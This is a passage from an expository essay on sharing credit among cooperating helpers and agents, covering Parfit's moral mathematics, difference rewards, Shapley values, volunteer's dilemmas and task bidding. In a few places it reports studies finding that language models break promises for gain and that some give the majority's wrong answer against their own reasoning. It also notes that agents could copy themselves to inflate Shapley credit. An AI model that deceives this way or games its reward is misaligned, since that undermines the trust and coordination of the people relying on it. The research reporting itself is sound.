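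Parfit then repairs the share view by counting the rescuer's effect on other people's shares. When she joins, the other four people's shares each fall from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting that loss from her own share of 20 leaves 0, so she should save the ten.

The other step comes from his Second Rescue Mission, in which only four people can reach the platform and the miners die if any of the four stays away. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share at the platform is only 25, but by joining she also raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25. Those 75 lives plus her own 25 make 100, so she should join.

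With both corrections, the share view becomes a difference reward, because a helper's share plus the net effect of its presence on the other shares always equals the change in the total. At A, each of the four helpers has a share of 2.5. Each helper's presence also lowers the other three shares from 3.33 to 2.5 each, a combined loss of 2.5, so its credit is 0.

These credits can add up to too much as well as too little. Each of the four indispensable rescuers gets credit for all hundred lives, which makes 400 in total. Parfit sees no objection to this, because each rescuer does save a hundred people, with the help of the others. The number causes trouble only if someone adds it up or divides a budget by it. (The Shapley value, which averages a helper's added value over every order in which the helpers could have joined, avoids this.)

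Parfit's test also differs from the difference reward in a way that matters when helpers watch one another. Suppose four people are on the platform and the fifth is standing by. A difference reward holds everyone else's actions fixed, so it credits each of the four with 100 lives and gives none of them a reason to leave. Parfit compares what would really happen, and if one of the four left, the fifth would step in. In his smaller example, a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If someone else will certainly save the life and nobody else can save the arm, she should save the arm, but a difference reward with fixed actions would favor saving the life.

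### What the helpers do together

None of this identifies who saved the miners when five people stand on a platform that needs only four. The difficulty is greater with harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither made him worse off, given what the other did. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the problem this raises for consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Consequentialism condemns an act only if the act makes a difference, so it seems unable to condemn acts that together do great harm.

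In 1984, Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, and can be what someone ought to do because it is one of a set that together benefit them. To decide which acts belong to the set, he proposed finding the smallest group of people for which the harm or benefit would not have occurred if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", Fred Astaire could count as one of the killers, because the man would also have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had all acted differently.

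The four helpers at A fit this definition. A goes unserved only if all four stay away, so the group that served it consists of exactly those four. The crowded platform doesn't fit because it has no single smallest group. The lift would not have moved if any two of the five people had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups, each with two members. Parfit saw this problem and added a rule about size. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have stayed away without reducing the benefit, and anyone who believes that a group is too large, or would be if they joined, has no moral reason to join.

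He illustrates the rule with a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. The cart is full when one more person arrives with a pint. If this latecomer pours it in, a pint overflows, and the wounded would have had as much water without any one of the 1,001 people. The thousand still did what they ought to have done, because they had no reason to expect the latecomer. He had no reason to add his pint, because he could see that the cart was full. Everyone's credit is 0, so the difference in judgment comes entirely from what each had reason to believe.

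*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) reviews two objections to the appeal to sets of acts. Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists make no mistake when they judge an act by its own effects alone. Ben Eggleston thought it was a mistake, but argued that avoiding it commits Parfit to the view that merely taking part has moral worth, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. Petersson replies that an act can be among the causes of an outcome without changing whether the outcome occurs. Each gunman's bullet is causally linked to the death, and this link places the gunman in the group. On that account, a helper that worked on A has a claim to credit that an idle helper lacks, even though G would have been the same without either.

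Parfit (1988) gave up the appeal to sets in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, writing that "the mistake was mine". He separates what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given the evidence. Given all the facts, the two gunmen together acted wrongly, but neither did so individually. Blame depends on the evidence, and a gunman who didn't know about the other had every reason to think he was ending a life.

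The same distinction applies to help. A helper that went to A made a good decision if it had good reason to expect nobody else there, and a poor one if it could see three others there. An operator judging helpers' choices should look at what each helper could see at the time, which the difference reward leaves out.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for the causal question. They count the smallest number of changes, k, that would have to occur elsewhere before the outcome depended on the helper. The helper's *degree of responsibility* is then

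1/(k + 1).

If the helper isn't a cause, its degree is 0. For a helper at A, the other three would all have to be absent before A depended on it, so k is 3 and its degree is 1/4. Their example is an election that one candidate wins 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

| Case | k | Degree of responsibility | Credit by difference |
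|---|---|---|---|
| Four helpers at A, one enough | 3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Five rescuers, four needed | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Four rescuers, four needed | 0 | 1 | 100 lives |
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 0 |

The degree thus shows how much surplus help there was, which a credit of 0 does not show. But the degrees don't divide the credit among the helpers, since they need not add up to 1. The four at A happen to, but those of the five rescuers add up to 2.5. Helpers also shouldn't use the degree to decide where to go. If the rescuer in the First Rescue Mission multiplied her degree of 1/2 by the hundred lives, going to the platform would seem to be worth 50 lives, and she would again leave the other ten people to die.

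Timing can change the degrees. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, if two agents submit the same bug fix and a maintainer merges only one, the degree is 1/2 for the agent whose fix was merged and 0 for the other, although neither agent made a difference to whether the bug got fixed.

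Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thinks possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern stress that these numbers don't settle moral responsibility, since they ignore the agents' intentions and the alternatives open to them.

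### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Zero credit becomes dangerous when helpers predict it, because a helper may reason that somebody else will surely serve A, so its own work there would add nothing. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) discusses a version of this reasoning about harm, called the *inefficacy argument*, on which nobody has a climate-related reason to stay at home if one more car journey makes no difference to the climate.

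A helper can safely reason this way about A only if it knows that another helper will come. Otherwise it should multiply the value of meeting the need by the chance that its own help will be decisive. Parfit does this calculation for an American presidential election, using an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. With two hundred million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if electing the better candidate would give them an average benefit greater than half the burden of voting.

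When helpers choose at the same moment, each one's chance of being decisive depends on how the others reason. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of n players can volunteer, which lowers their own payoff by c. If at least one does, every player gains b, which is larger than c. *Coopshift* (2026), which includes a three-player version among its games for language models, notes that the pure equilibria have exactly one volunteer. As in the bar problem, identical players who can't communicate can only follow a shared random rule.

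Let q be the probability that each player abstains. A volunteer receives b − c for certain. An abstainer receives b unless all the other n − 1 players also abstain, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>). In equilibrium the two must be equal, which gives

q = (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>.

The chance that nobody volunteers is q<sup>n</sup>. The table shows the results when volunteering costs a tenth of the benefit.

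| Players | Each one volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Two or more volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 4 | 54% | 4.6% | 74% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 70% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 67% |

Adding players makes the group less reliable and barely reduces duplicated effort. With ten players, about two games in three have surplus volunteers, and one in thirteen has no volunteers at all.

Selfishness accounts for part of the failure, since each player ignores what volunteering would do for the other nine. If all ten used the probability that was best for the group, the chance that nobody volunteered would be only 0.6%. But well-meaning helpers can fail as often as selfish ones. Suppose a need is worth b in total, and a helper who serves it gives up other useful work worth c. Under difference rewards, serving the need earns b × q<sup>n−1</sup> on average, and the other work earns c.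 Setting these equal gives the same q as before. In this version, the best random rule that ten identical helpers can share still leaves the need unserved 7.7% of the time, and they can do better only by breaking the symmetry or seeing one another's choices.

People don't follow the theory closely. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but that experiments have typically not found larger groups ending up without a volunteer more often. Psychologists know the individual decline from emergencies, where each bystander feels less responsible when others are present. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this decline even when players' sense of responsibility doesn't change.

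AI agents may not behave as people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with published results on people. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, people cooperated between 20% and 50% of the time, depending on the study. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more often or never cooperating. Models may not respond much to incentives either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models contributed just as much to a shared fund when it returned nothing. It also cites work in which reasoning models let others pay.

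The experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used a volunteer's dilemma in which a volunteer received nothing, an abstainer received $1 if someone else volunteered, and everyone lost $5 if nobody did. With these payoffs, the equilibrium chance that nobody volunteers rises from about 7% with three players to about 14% with ten. The main finding was that leading models easily break public promises when doing so benefits them. This concerns honesty, not how often a group ends up without a volunteer, but it is relevant to any scheme in which helpers announce their plans. If an agent promises to serve a need and then doesn't, the need may be less likely to be met than if the agent had said nothing, because the promise keeps other helpers away.

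*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also found that agents can do less work because they believe others have done it. It reports 22,500 runs on existing tests of research, programming and conversation. Telling a model that its peers had reached a consensus was enough to reduce its effort. In some runs the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning, then gave the majority's wrong one. Each model had already been assigned a problem, so the experiment measured how hard agents work on a task, not whether anyone takes it on. Together, these studies give designers a reason to watch for needs that every agent leaves to another, but they don't show how common such needs are.

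A group can prevent this by making one helper responsible for each need. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a related result about joint decisions. Two agents avoid diffusing responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and a larger group avoids it only if its members elect a single agent to decide.

### Needs that take several helpers

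A helper's credit can also be zero because too few others have come. Need E from the earlier example is worth 20, but only if two helpers serve it together. A lone helper at E adds nothing, so its difference reward is 0, the same as the fourth helper's at A. The helper at A should leave, but the one at E may be right to stay, because a second helper joining it would produce the full 20.

Parfit compares such situations to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. Two idle helpers who both ignore E are in a "flat valley", where they can improve the outcome only by moving together. Going to E is then the sensible gamble, since it can't lower G and might raise it. If a helper must abandon D to go there, the helpers are on a low peak, where moving alone makes the outcome worse, so each needs to know what the other will do.

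Agents that learn by trial and error can take a very long time to discover such needs. Suppose twelve robots each pick one of ten sites at random. The chance that at least three pick a particular site is about 11%, but the chance that at least six do is only 0.05%, or about once in 1,800 rounds. In the other rounds, the robots that picked that site learn nothing from either G or the difference reward.

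*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) fills this gap by counting hypothetical partners. It compares the actual G with what G would be if copies of the helper were also present, adding copies until the reward is no longer zero. It then uses the higher of this figure and the ordinary difference reward, since enough real partners may already be present.

For a lone helper at E, adding one copy of it would raise G by 20, so its reward is 20 instead of 0. This gives it a reason to go there and wait. A second helper at E then completes the pair and receives an ordinary difference reward of 20. At A, more copies of a fifth or sixth helper would add nothing, so D++ doesn't encourage helpers to crowd around a need that already has enough of them.

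The tests used simulated robots that had to observe points of interest in groups. An evolutionary method trained the neural network that controlled each robot.

| Robots | Points of interest | Robots required at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 12, all alike | 10 | 3 |
| 12, all alike | 10 | 6 |
| 9, of three types | 15 | 1 of each type |
| 9, of three types | 15 | 3 of one type and 1 of each other type |

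Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that D++ outperformed both G and the ordinary difference reward. Robots trained with those two rewards did worse as a point required more robots or a mixture of types, while robots trained with D++ still learned to score well. In mixed teams, copies of one robot can't replace a missing robot of another type, so the designer also has to decide which hypothetical partners to add.

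D++ loses the guarantee that a helper can't gain by lowering G. If there is one helper at each of A, B, C and D, and the helper at D moves to E, its reward rises from 4 to 20 but G falls from 25 to 21. If the helper at C follows, G rises to 36, which is higher than before either helper moved. If nobody follows, the group has lost the value of D and gained nothing in return.

Helpers can also wait in different places. Suppose one helper is waiting at each of two needs like E. Each receives 20 for waiting and would receive 20 for joining the other, so neither has a reason to move. They have achieved nothing, yet their rewards add up to 40. Real learners explore at random, so one might still move by chance.

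Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer change the training instead. They start agents on easier versions of the task and gradually increase its size and the number of agents that each part requires. In most of their tests, combining this with difference rewards improved performance, by up to 56%. Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that reshaped rewards still depend on agents finding good joint actions by chance. For example, a robot has to reach a site before D++ can reward it for waiting there.

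## Rules for sharing credit and the needs they leave unserved

An *equal-share reward* removes the zero credits at A by dividing a need's value equally among the helpers who served it. Each of the four helpers then receives 2.5, and the credits add up to G.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives the same result here. It credits each helper with what it adds to G when the helpers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The first helper to reach A adds 10 and the others add nothing. Each helper comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so its average credit is 2.5. The two rules give the same result whenever any one helper is enough to meet a need.

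Equal shares and the Shapley value can differ when helpers have different abilities. Suppose a need worth 12 takes one specialist and one assistant, and one specialist and two assistants turn up. Equal shares give each helper 4. The Shapley value gives the specialist 8 and each assistant 2, because either assistant could do the assistant's part but only the specialist could do the specialist's.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make the Shapley value attractive: helpers who contribute equally get equal credit, helpers who never add anything get none, and the credits sum to the total. Shapley's proof that it is the only such rule also requires a fourth property, that the credits for two separate jobs add up to the credit for both together.

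### Half of A beats all of D

Suppose the helpers in the four-need example start with one at each need and can then choose where to go under equal shares. The helper at D earns 4 but would earn 5, half of 10, by joining the helper at A, so it moves. The two helpers at A now earn 5 each, the one at B earns 6 and the one at C earns 5. The best alternative for any of them is 4 at D, so nobody moves again.

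No other assignment of helpers to needs is stable. G is 21 out of 25, far better than the 10 under full-value rewards, but D goes unserved. The credits of 5, 5, 6 and 5 add up to 21, so an operator checking them would find nothing wrong. But the second helper at A adds nothing to G, and its 5 comes entirely from the first helper's share. A way of splitting credit that looks fair after the work is done can therefore lead helpers to choose the wrong need beforehand.

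The loss can be larger. If B, C and D were worth only 2.4 each, all four helpers would stay at A and get 2.5 each, and G would be 10 out of a possible 17.2. If a hundred helpers faced one need worth 100 and ninety-nine needs worth slightly less than 1 each, all the helpers would choose the big need and achieve about half of the possible total.

### Why the loss stops at half

Equal shares can't do worse than that in a covering problem. The guarantee comes from Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, and holds for a wide class of reward rules, including difference rewards. Every stable pattern achieves at least half of the best possible G if three conditions hold:

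- An extra helper never lowers G, and it adds no more to a large group than to a smaller one within it.
- Each helper's reward is at least what its presence adds to G.
- The rewards add up to no more than G.

*Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) gives a short version of the proof, which compares a stable pattern with the best arrangement by combining them. Each helper in the stable pattern gets a double, placed where that helper would be in the best arrangement. The enlarged group serves everything the best arrangement serves, so its G is at least as high.

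However, the doubles together add at most G. Each double adds no more at its need than its original would earn by moving there, and because the pattern is stable, that is no more than the original earns now. The originals' current rewards sum to at most G, so the best arrangement is worth at most twice the stable one. In the four-need example under equal shares, the doubles add only 4, the value of D.

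The guarantee does not apply to full-value rewards, which violate its third condition. It also does not apply to the crowded bar or to need E, which takes two helpers, because both violate the first condition.

With difference rewards, helpers serve all four needs in the running example, but they can miss nearly half of the best possible G when they differ in what they can do. Suppose need X is worth 11, Y is worth 10 and Z is worth 1. One helper can serve X or Y, and the other can serve X or Z. If the first takes X and the second takes Z, G is 12. The first would earn less at Y, and the second would earn nothing at X, so both stay. If the first served Y and the second served X, G would be 21, the highest possible.

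Splitting credit equally solves this case. The second helper would earn 5.5 by joining the first at X, so it moves there. The first helper's credit falls from 11 to 5.5, so it leaves for Y, which only it can serve. Giving credit for duplicated effort can be useful because it leads a flexible helper to leave a need to a less flexible one.

### How much to pay a second helper

Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, presents a result he had published the year before on how to strike this balance. Let f(j) be the fraction of a need's value that each helper receives when j helpers serve it. Equal shares set f(j) to 1/j. Difference rewards set f(1) to 1 and every later fraction to 0. Gairing considers rules that pay a lone helper in full and never pay more as the crowd grows. For each number of helpers, calculate

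j × f(j) − f(j + 1),

and let χ be the largest result. Every stable pattern then achieves at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best G.

The formula comes from comparing each helper's pay with what it could earn at its place in the best arrangement. The j helpers at a need collect j × f(j) of its value between them. If a helper's best place is an unserved need, it must already earn at least that need's full value, or it would move there. If its best place already has j helpers, it must earn at least f(j + 1) of that need's value. Subtracting the second kind of pay from the total leaves j × f(j) − f(j + 1) at each served need, and this remainder limits how much value can go unserved. (A served need that the best arrangement skips takes a little more care, but the bound still holds.)

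| Helpers at the need | Equal shares | Difference rewards | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Very many | Close to 1 | 0 | 0.58 |

Equal shares pay too much to large crowds, and difference rewards pay too little to a second helper. Both have a χ of 1, so both guarantee only half. Gairing's rule makes the quantity the same for every crowd size. It starts at f(1) = 1 and calculates each later fraction from the one before:

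f(j + 1) = j × f(j) − 1/(e − 1).

The fractions are 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and so on. Since 1/(e − 1) is about 0.58, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

No rule that depends only on a need's value and the number of helpers serving it can guarantee more. Gairing shows this with a family of branching networks. In a small example, eleven needs of equal value form a tree. The top need has two needs below it, each of those has two below it, and each of those four has one below it. Each of the tree's ten links has its own helper, which can serve the need at either end, and an eleventh helper can serve only the top need.

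Suppose each of the ten serves the upper end of its link. The top need then has three helpers, those in the next row have two each, those in the third row have one each, and the four at the bottom have none. A helper that moved down would join a need with one helper fewer than its own, so its group would be the same size as before and its credit would be unchanged under any rule of this kind. The pattern is therefore stable, and seven of the eleven needs, or 64%, are served. If all ten moved down together, they would serve all eleven. In larger trees, the share served falls towards 63%.

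In some problems, a helper's choice can serve several needs at once, as when a sensor placed at one site covers several streets. Even a central program can't guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible result for such problems in a reasonable time, unless the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is false. When each helper picks a single need, a central program can find the best assignment quickly, so any loss comes from leaving the choice to the helpers.

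The guarantee also applies only once the helpers have settled. They always settle eventually, by Rosenthal's theorem, but Gairing proves that finding a stable pattern is as hard as a class of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. If the needs have modest whole-number values, cutting payments to zero when more than a certain number of helpers choose the same need limits how many moves they make before settling, but slightly weakens the guarantee.

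### The worst stable pattern and the best one

Gairing's rule doesn't help in the four-need example. A second helper at A receives 4.18, still more than the 4 it would get at D, so D stays unserved and G is again 21. G reaches 25 with difference rewards, although their guarantee is weaker.

In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) proved a trade-off for rules that use only local information (the value of a need and the number of helpers pursuing it). If such a rule guarantees more than half of the best possible total value in the worst stable arrangement, it can't also guarantee that the best arrangement is stable.

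To see why, start from a good arrangement with one helper at a need worth 1, and suppose that j − 1 other helpers each serve their own need worth slightly less than f(j). Each of them would rather join the first helper. When they all leave, the group loses almost (j − 1) × f(j), so G in the best stable pattern can be as low as 1/(1 + (j − 1) × f(j)) of the best G. Only difference rewards avoid this loss for every j, because they give a second helper no credit, but that also allowed the helpers at X and Z to get stuck.

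If a designer wants at least 60% at every stable pattern, the formulas give a compromise rule that guarantees at least 75% at the best one. The rule gives a lone helper full credit, each of two helpers a third, and three or more helpers none. The table compares it with the other rules, using guarantees that hold for groups of any size.

| Rule | Pay to each helper when A has 1, 2, 3 or 4 | G in the four-need example | Guarantee at the worst stable pattern | Guarantee at the best stable pattern |
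|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | None | None |
| Equal shares | 10, 5, 3.33, 2.50 | 21 | 50% | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 10, 4.18, 2.54, 1.80 | 21 | 63% | 63% |
| Compromise | 10, 3.33, 0, 0 | 25 | 60% | 75% |
| Difference rewards | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 50% | 100% |

Which guarantee matters more depends on how the helpers reach a stable pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some learning methods lead groups to the best stable pattern, which favours difference rewards. If the helpers may stop at any stable pattern, the guarantee for the worst one is the safer guide. Both guarantees also assume the worst possible set of needs, so a designer who knows roughly what the needs look like may do better by testing the rules on typical examples.

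Rewarding every helper with G itself doesn't escape the conflict, since its worst stable pattern can also be as low as half. A scheme that Ramaswamy and colleagues propose does escape it, by giving helpers a little extra information. Each helper compares two needs: the best one it could serve without duplicating anyone, and the best unserved one that a chain of moves could reach. If the second is more valuable, the helper follows Gairing's rule, and otherwise it follows difference rewards. This guarantees 63% at the worst stable pattern and 100% at the best.

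In the case of X, Y and Z, the second helper learns that an unserved need worth 10 is within reach of a helper it could displace. It switches to Gairing's rule, under which it would get 4.6 at X instead of 1 at Z, so it moves to X. The first helper then goes to Y. In the four-need example, every helper can serve every need itself, so the helpers always use difference rewards and serve all four. The drawback is that someone has to pass information about distant needs through the group, which a purely local rule doesn't require.

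### When the credits must add up to G

Equal shares do badly in both guarantee columns, but according to *Distributed control and game design* (2019), they are the only rule of this type under which the credit given out always adds up to exactly G. Economists call such rules *budget-balanced*.

Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, proved that a budget-balanced rule, which shares out exactly G, can't guarantee that the best arrangement is stable if the rule is also local and works for any number of needs. They had already proved a version of this in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009).

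However a rule splits credit between two helpers, some set of needs will lead them to duplicate effort. When both serve a need worth 10, the rule must pay out the whole 10, so at least one of them receives 5 or more, even if the rule favours one over the other. Suppose that this helper could instead serve a need worth 4, and that the other can serve only the first need. G is highest, at 14, when they serve different needs. But the first helper receives more by joining the other, which lowers G to 10.

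Their other result is that guaranteeing that a stable pattern exists under the same restrictions requires computing a Shapley value, which can take too long in a large system. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) extends this by showing that every rule with such a guarantee is equivalent to some version of the Shapley value, possibly one that gives certain helpers extra weight or priority.

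Even the Shapley value loses this guarantee in some settings where helpers have their own costs. *Compensation Design* (2026) finds that Shapley payments may leave no stable pattern of who takes part when agents' costs of taking part are private and the payments must stay within budget no matter who does.

Marden and Wierman avoid both of the limits they identified by letting rewards depend on an additional record of the system's state, and Ramaswamy and colleagues later did the same for covering problems. A designer of software agents can often drop budget balance, because a training reward is a number in a program and nothing goes wrong if the rewards add up to less than G. Budget balance matters when the rewards are real money, or when an organisation wants to report who achieved what without counting anything twice.

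### Judging the impact of donors

Charitable donors face this reporting problem. They usually judge a gift by its *counterfactual impact*, which is another name for a difference reward. Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that donors should use the Shapley value instead.

In one of his examples, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a joint project worth 15, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both gifts. If they fund separate projects, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, although the total is 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours the separate projects, which produce more in total.

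Donors who maximise counterfactual impact could end up with either the joint project or the separate ones. Sempere concludes that they would end up with the joint one, but a donor who switched to it alone would pay for half of a project and achieve nothing. Both outcomes are stable under difference rewards, but only the better one is stable under the Shapley value, which is an advantage when donors choose at the same time.

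The advantage disappears if Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15, or fund a separate project and produce 10. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so following it would lead her to the worse choice. Dividing credit equally has the same fault in Parfit's rescue example.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that Bob has already made his decision, so the calculation should treat his gift as fixed. Alice is then the only player, and her Shapley value for completing the project is 15. This solves the problem, but it makes the Shapley value a difference reward whenever the other choices are settled.

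People disagree about how often other donors' gifts are already settled. Large donors deal with one another year after year, and a foundation may give less to a charity because it expects others to fill the gap. Another donor who treats the foundation's current gift as fixed would then miss how their own policy affects its later gifts. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends using the Shapley value for such cooperative giving, where each donor could otherwise claim too much or too little credit for a joint result.

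Sempere also claims more broadly that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the group gets the greatest total value for its money. The four-need example is a counterexample, because even if every helper has the same budget, the fourth still prefers half the credit for A to all the credit for D. In his informal proof, every dollar is a separate agent, and the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar are funded first. But a dollar's Shapley value includes credit for what other dollars would have achieved without it, so a project can keep attracting money after extra money has stopped helping.

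The same feature can give credit to someone who did nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had not, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, and the department has no other use for the money. The department's counterfactual impact is zero, but its Shapley value is $250,000. That could be reasonable as recognition for a reliable backup, but it would overstate the case for a second funder if used to decide where to send the next dollar.

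The result also depends on how the participants are counted. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose $100,000 reminder campaign raises the number by 500,000. If the state counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases.

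AI agents could easily manipulate the count. If one of the four helpers at A split itself into two copies, each of the five helpers would get 2, and the two copies would together collect 4 instead of 2.5.

Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible subgroup would have achieved. Ten donors form 1,024 subgroups, counting the empty one, and most of them never existed. Sempere acknowledges that large cases need approximation by sampling. Sampling reduces the computation, but it can't show what each subgroup would have achieved.

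### Shapley credit in training language-model teams

Computation is also the main obstacle in training teams of language models. A difference reward takes one extra score per agent, but an exact Shapley value requires a score for every subgroup of agents. Li and colleagues find Shapley-style credit appealing but too computationally demanding for long texts, so they trained their Thinker and Solver pairs with a difference reward instead.

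*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) builds on the Shapley value. Its method, SHARP, trains teams of agents that use external tools and gives each agent a reward with three parts. The first depends on whether the team's answer was correct and is the same for every agent. The second is a Shapley-based credit for the agent's own contribution, and the third rewards efficient tool use.

The shared part could matter for duplicated effort. If two agents research the same subtopic and either one's findings would have been enough, leave-one-out credit gives both of them nothing. Shapley credit gives each half, so on its own it could teach them to keep duplicating. Adding G to the reward can reverse this. In the four-need example, the second helper at A would receive 21 + 5 = 26, and moving to D would give it 25 + 4 = 29. Adding only a quarter of G would make it indifferent, and any larger fraction would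 send it to D. The drawback is that G brings back the noise from everyone else's choices.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) instead applies the Shapley value to self-interested agents, which negotiate over how to divide the reward and estimate what each contributed as they go. This could persuade an agent to take on unrewarding work that the others depend on. But an agent that bargains for a share of A may have the same reason to stay there as one that receives the share automatically.

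Answer accuracy is a weak test of whether any of these rewards reduces duplicated work, since a team can answer correctly while two of its agents repeat each other's work. A better test would be to train one team with leave-one-out credit and another with Shapley credit, then count the subtasks each team leaves undone.

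## Announcing tasks and bidding for them

Rewards can give a helper a reason to leave a crowded need, but helpers that choose at the same moment can still pick the same one. Bidding avoids this by deciding who takes each task before any work starts. Each helper reports how well it could do the task, and a rule picks one of them. A lock file, by contrast, gives the task to the first helper to claim it, even if another would do it better.

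### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a bidding scheme for computers that share no memory and have no central controller. For each task, one computer is the *manager* and another is the *contractor*. Any computer can play either role, and many play both at once for different tasks.

In Smith's example, a network of computers and sensors maps vehicle traffic over a large area. The computers exchange four main messages:

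1. **Announcement.** Computer 25 can process data but has no sensors, so it needs others to supply readings. It broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (having a sensor and being in area A), the information each bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Eligible computers compare the announcements they have received and prefer the nearest manager. Computer 42 bids just before the deadline, giving its position and listing three sensors.
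3. **Award.** The manager picks bidders that together cover its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It tells computer 42 to use two of its three.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends back its results, sometimes in instalments. The manager can also end the contract early.

The award prevents duplicated effort because no helper starts a task without one. If four identical helpers bid on a need that requires only one, the manager chooses one of them and can break the tie if their bids are equal. Identical helpers cannot reliably elect a leader themselves, so the manager fills that role.

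This protection covers only one announcement at a time. If two managers announce overlapping tasks, two contractors will do the same work under separate contracts. Likewise, in Anthropic's research system, two subagents studied the same supply chains because the lead agent gave them vague instructions. Bidding would not have helped, because the assignments themselves overlapped.

### When a contract goes wrong

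Smith gives three possible reasons why an announcement attracts no bids: every suitable computer is busy, no computer meets the conditions, or the suitable ones are free but rank other tasks higher. A manager can find out which by requesting an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". It can then wait, loosen the conditions or do the task itself. In the four-need example, "low ranking" is the reply to be expected for need D, because every helper ranks it below A, B and C. Under the protocol, though, D has a manager that keeps requesting bids for it.

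A helper can also win too many tasks. Smith lets a computer bid only when it is idle, and only once at each opportunity, but it may have several bids waiting for an answer and must honour them all. If it wins two tasks, the second waits in its queue even if another computer is idle. Winners could be allowed to refuse an award, but that takes at least one more message per contract. Computers could be limited to one outstanding bid each, but losers would then stay idle until the deadline, because managers don't tell them that they have lost. Telling them would add many messages when several computers bid for each task.

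If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. Deciding how long to wait is difficult because a slow contractor can look just like a failed one. If the manager gives up too soon, two helpers will end up doing the same task, but waiting too long leaves the need unmet.

Smith describes no similar remedy for a manager that fails. He argues that no single failure can block negotiation completely, because any computer can act as a manager, but this does not protect the failed manager's tasks. If a manager fails before awarding a task, the bidders hear nothing, just as they do when they lose. If it fails afterwards, the contractor has nobody to report to. When the failed manager was itself a contractor on a larger task, the manager above it can announce that larger task again, but the new contractor may repeat parts that others have already finished.

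### Choosing the best assignment

The Contract Net specifies how helpers and managers communicate but leaves each manager to decide which bid is best. Even if every manager chooses well for its own task, the group may do badly. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, examined this problem for robots. They classify it by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can require several robots, and whether the robots assign tasks only for the present or plan a schedule. Four of the eight combinations show how the difficulty grows:

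| Tasks per robot at once | Robots per task | Planning | Example | Finding the best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Present only | One robot per target | Fast |
| One | One | Schedule | More tasks than robots | Very hard in general |
| One | Several | Present only | Need E, which takes two helpers | Very hard in general |
| Several | Several | Present only | Patrol robots that each watch for several kinds of event | Very hard in general |

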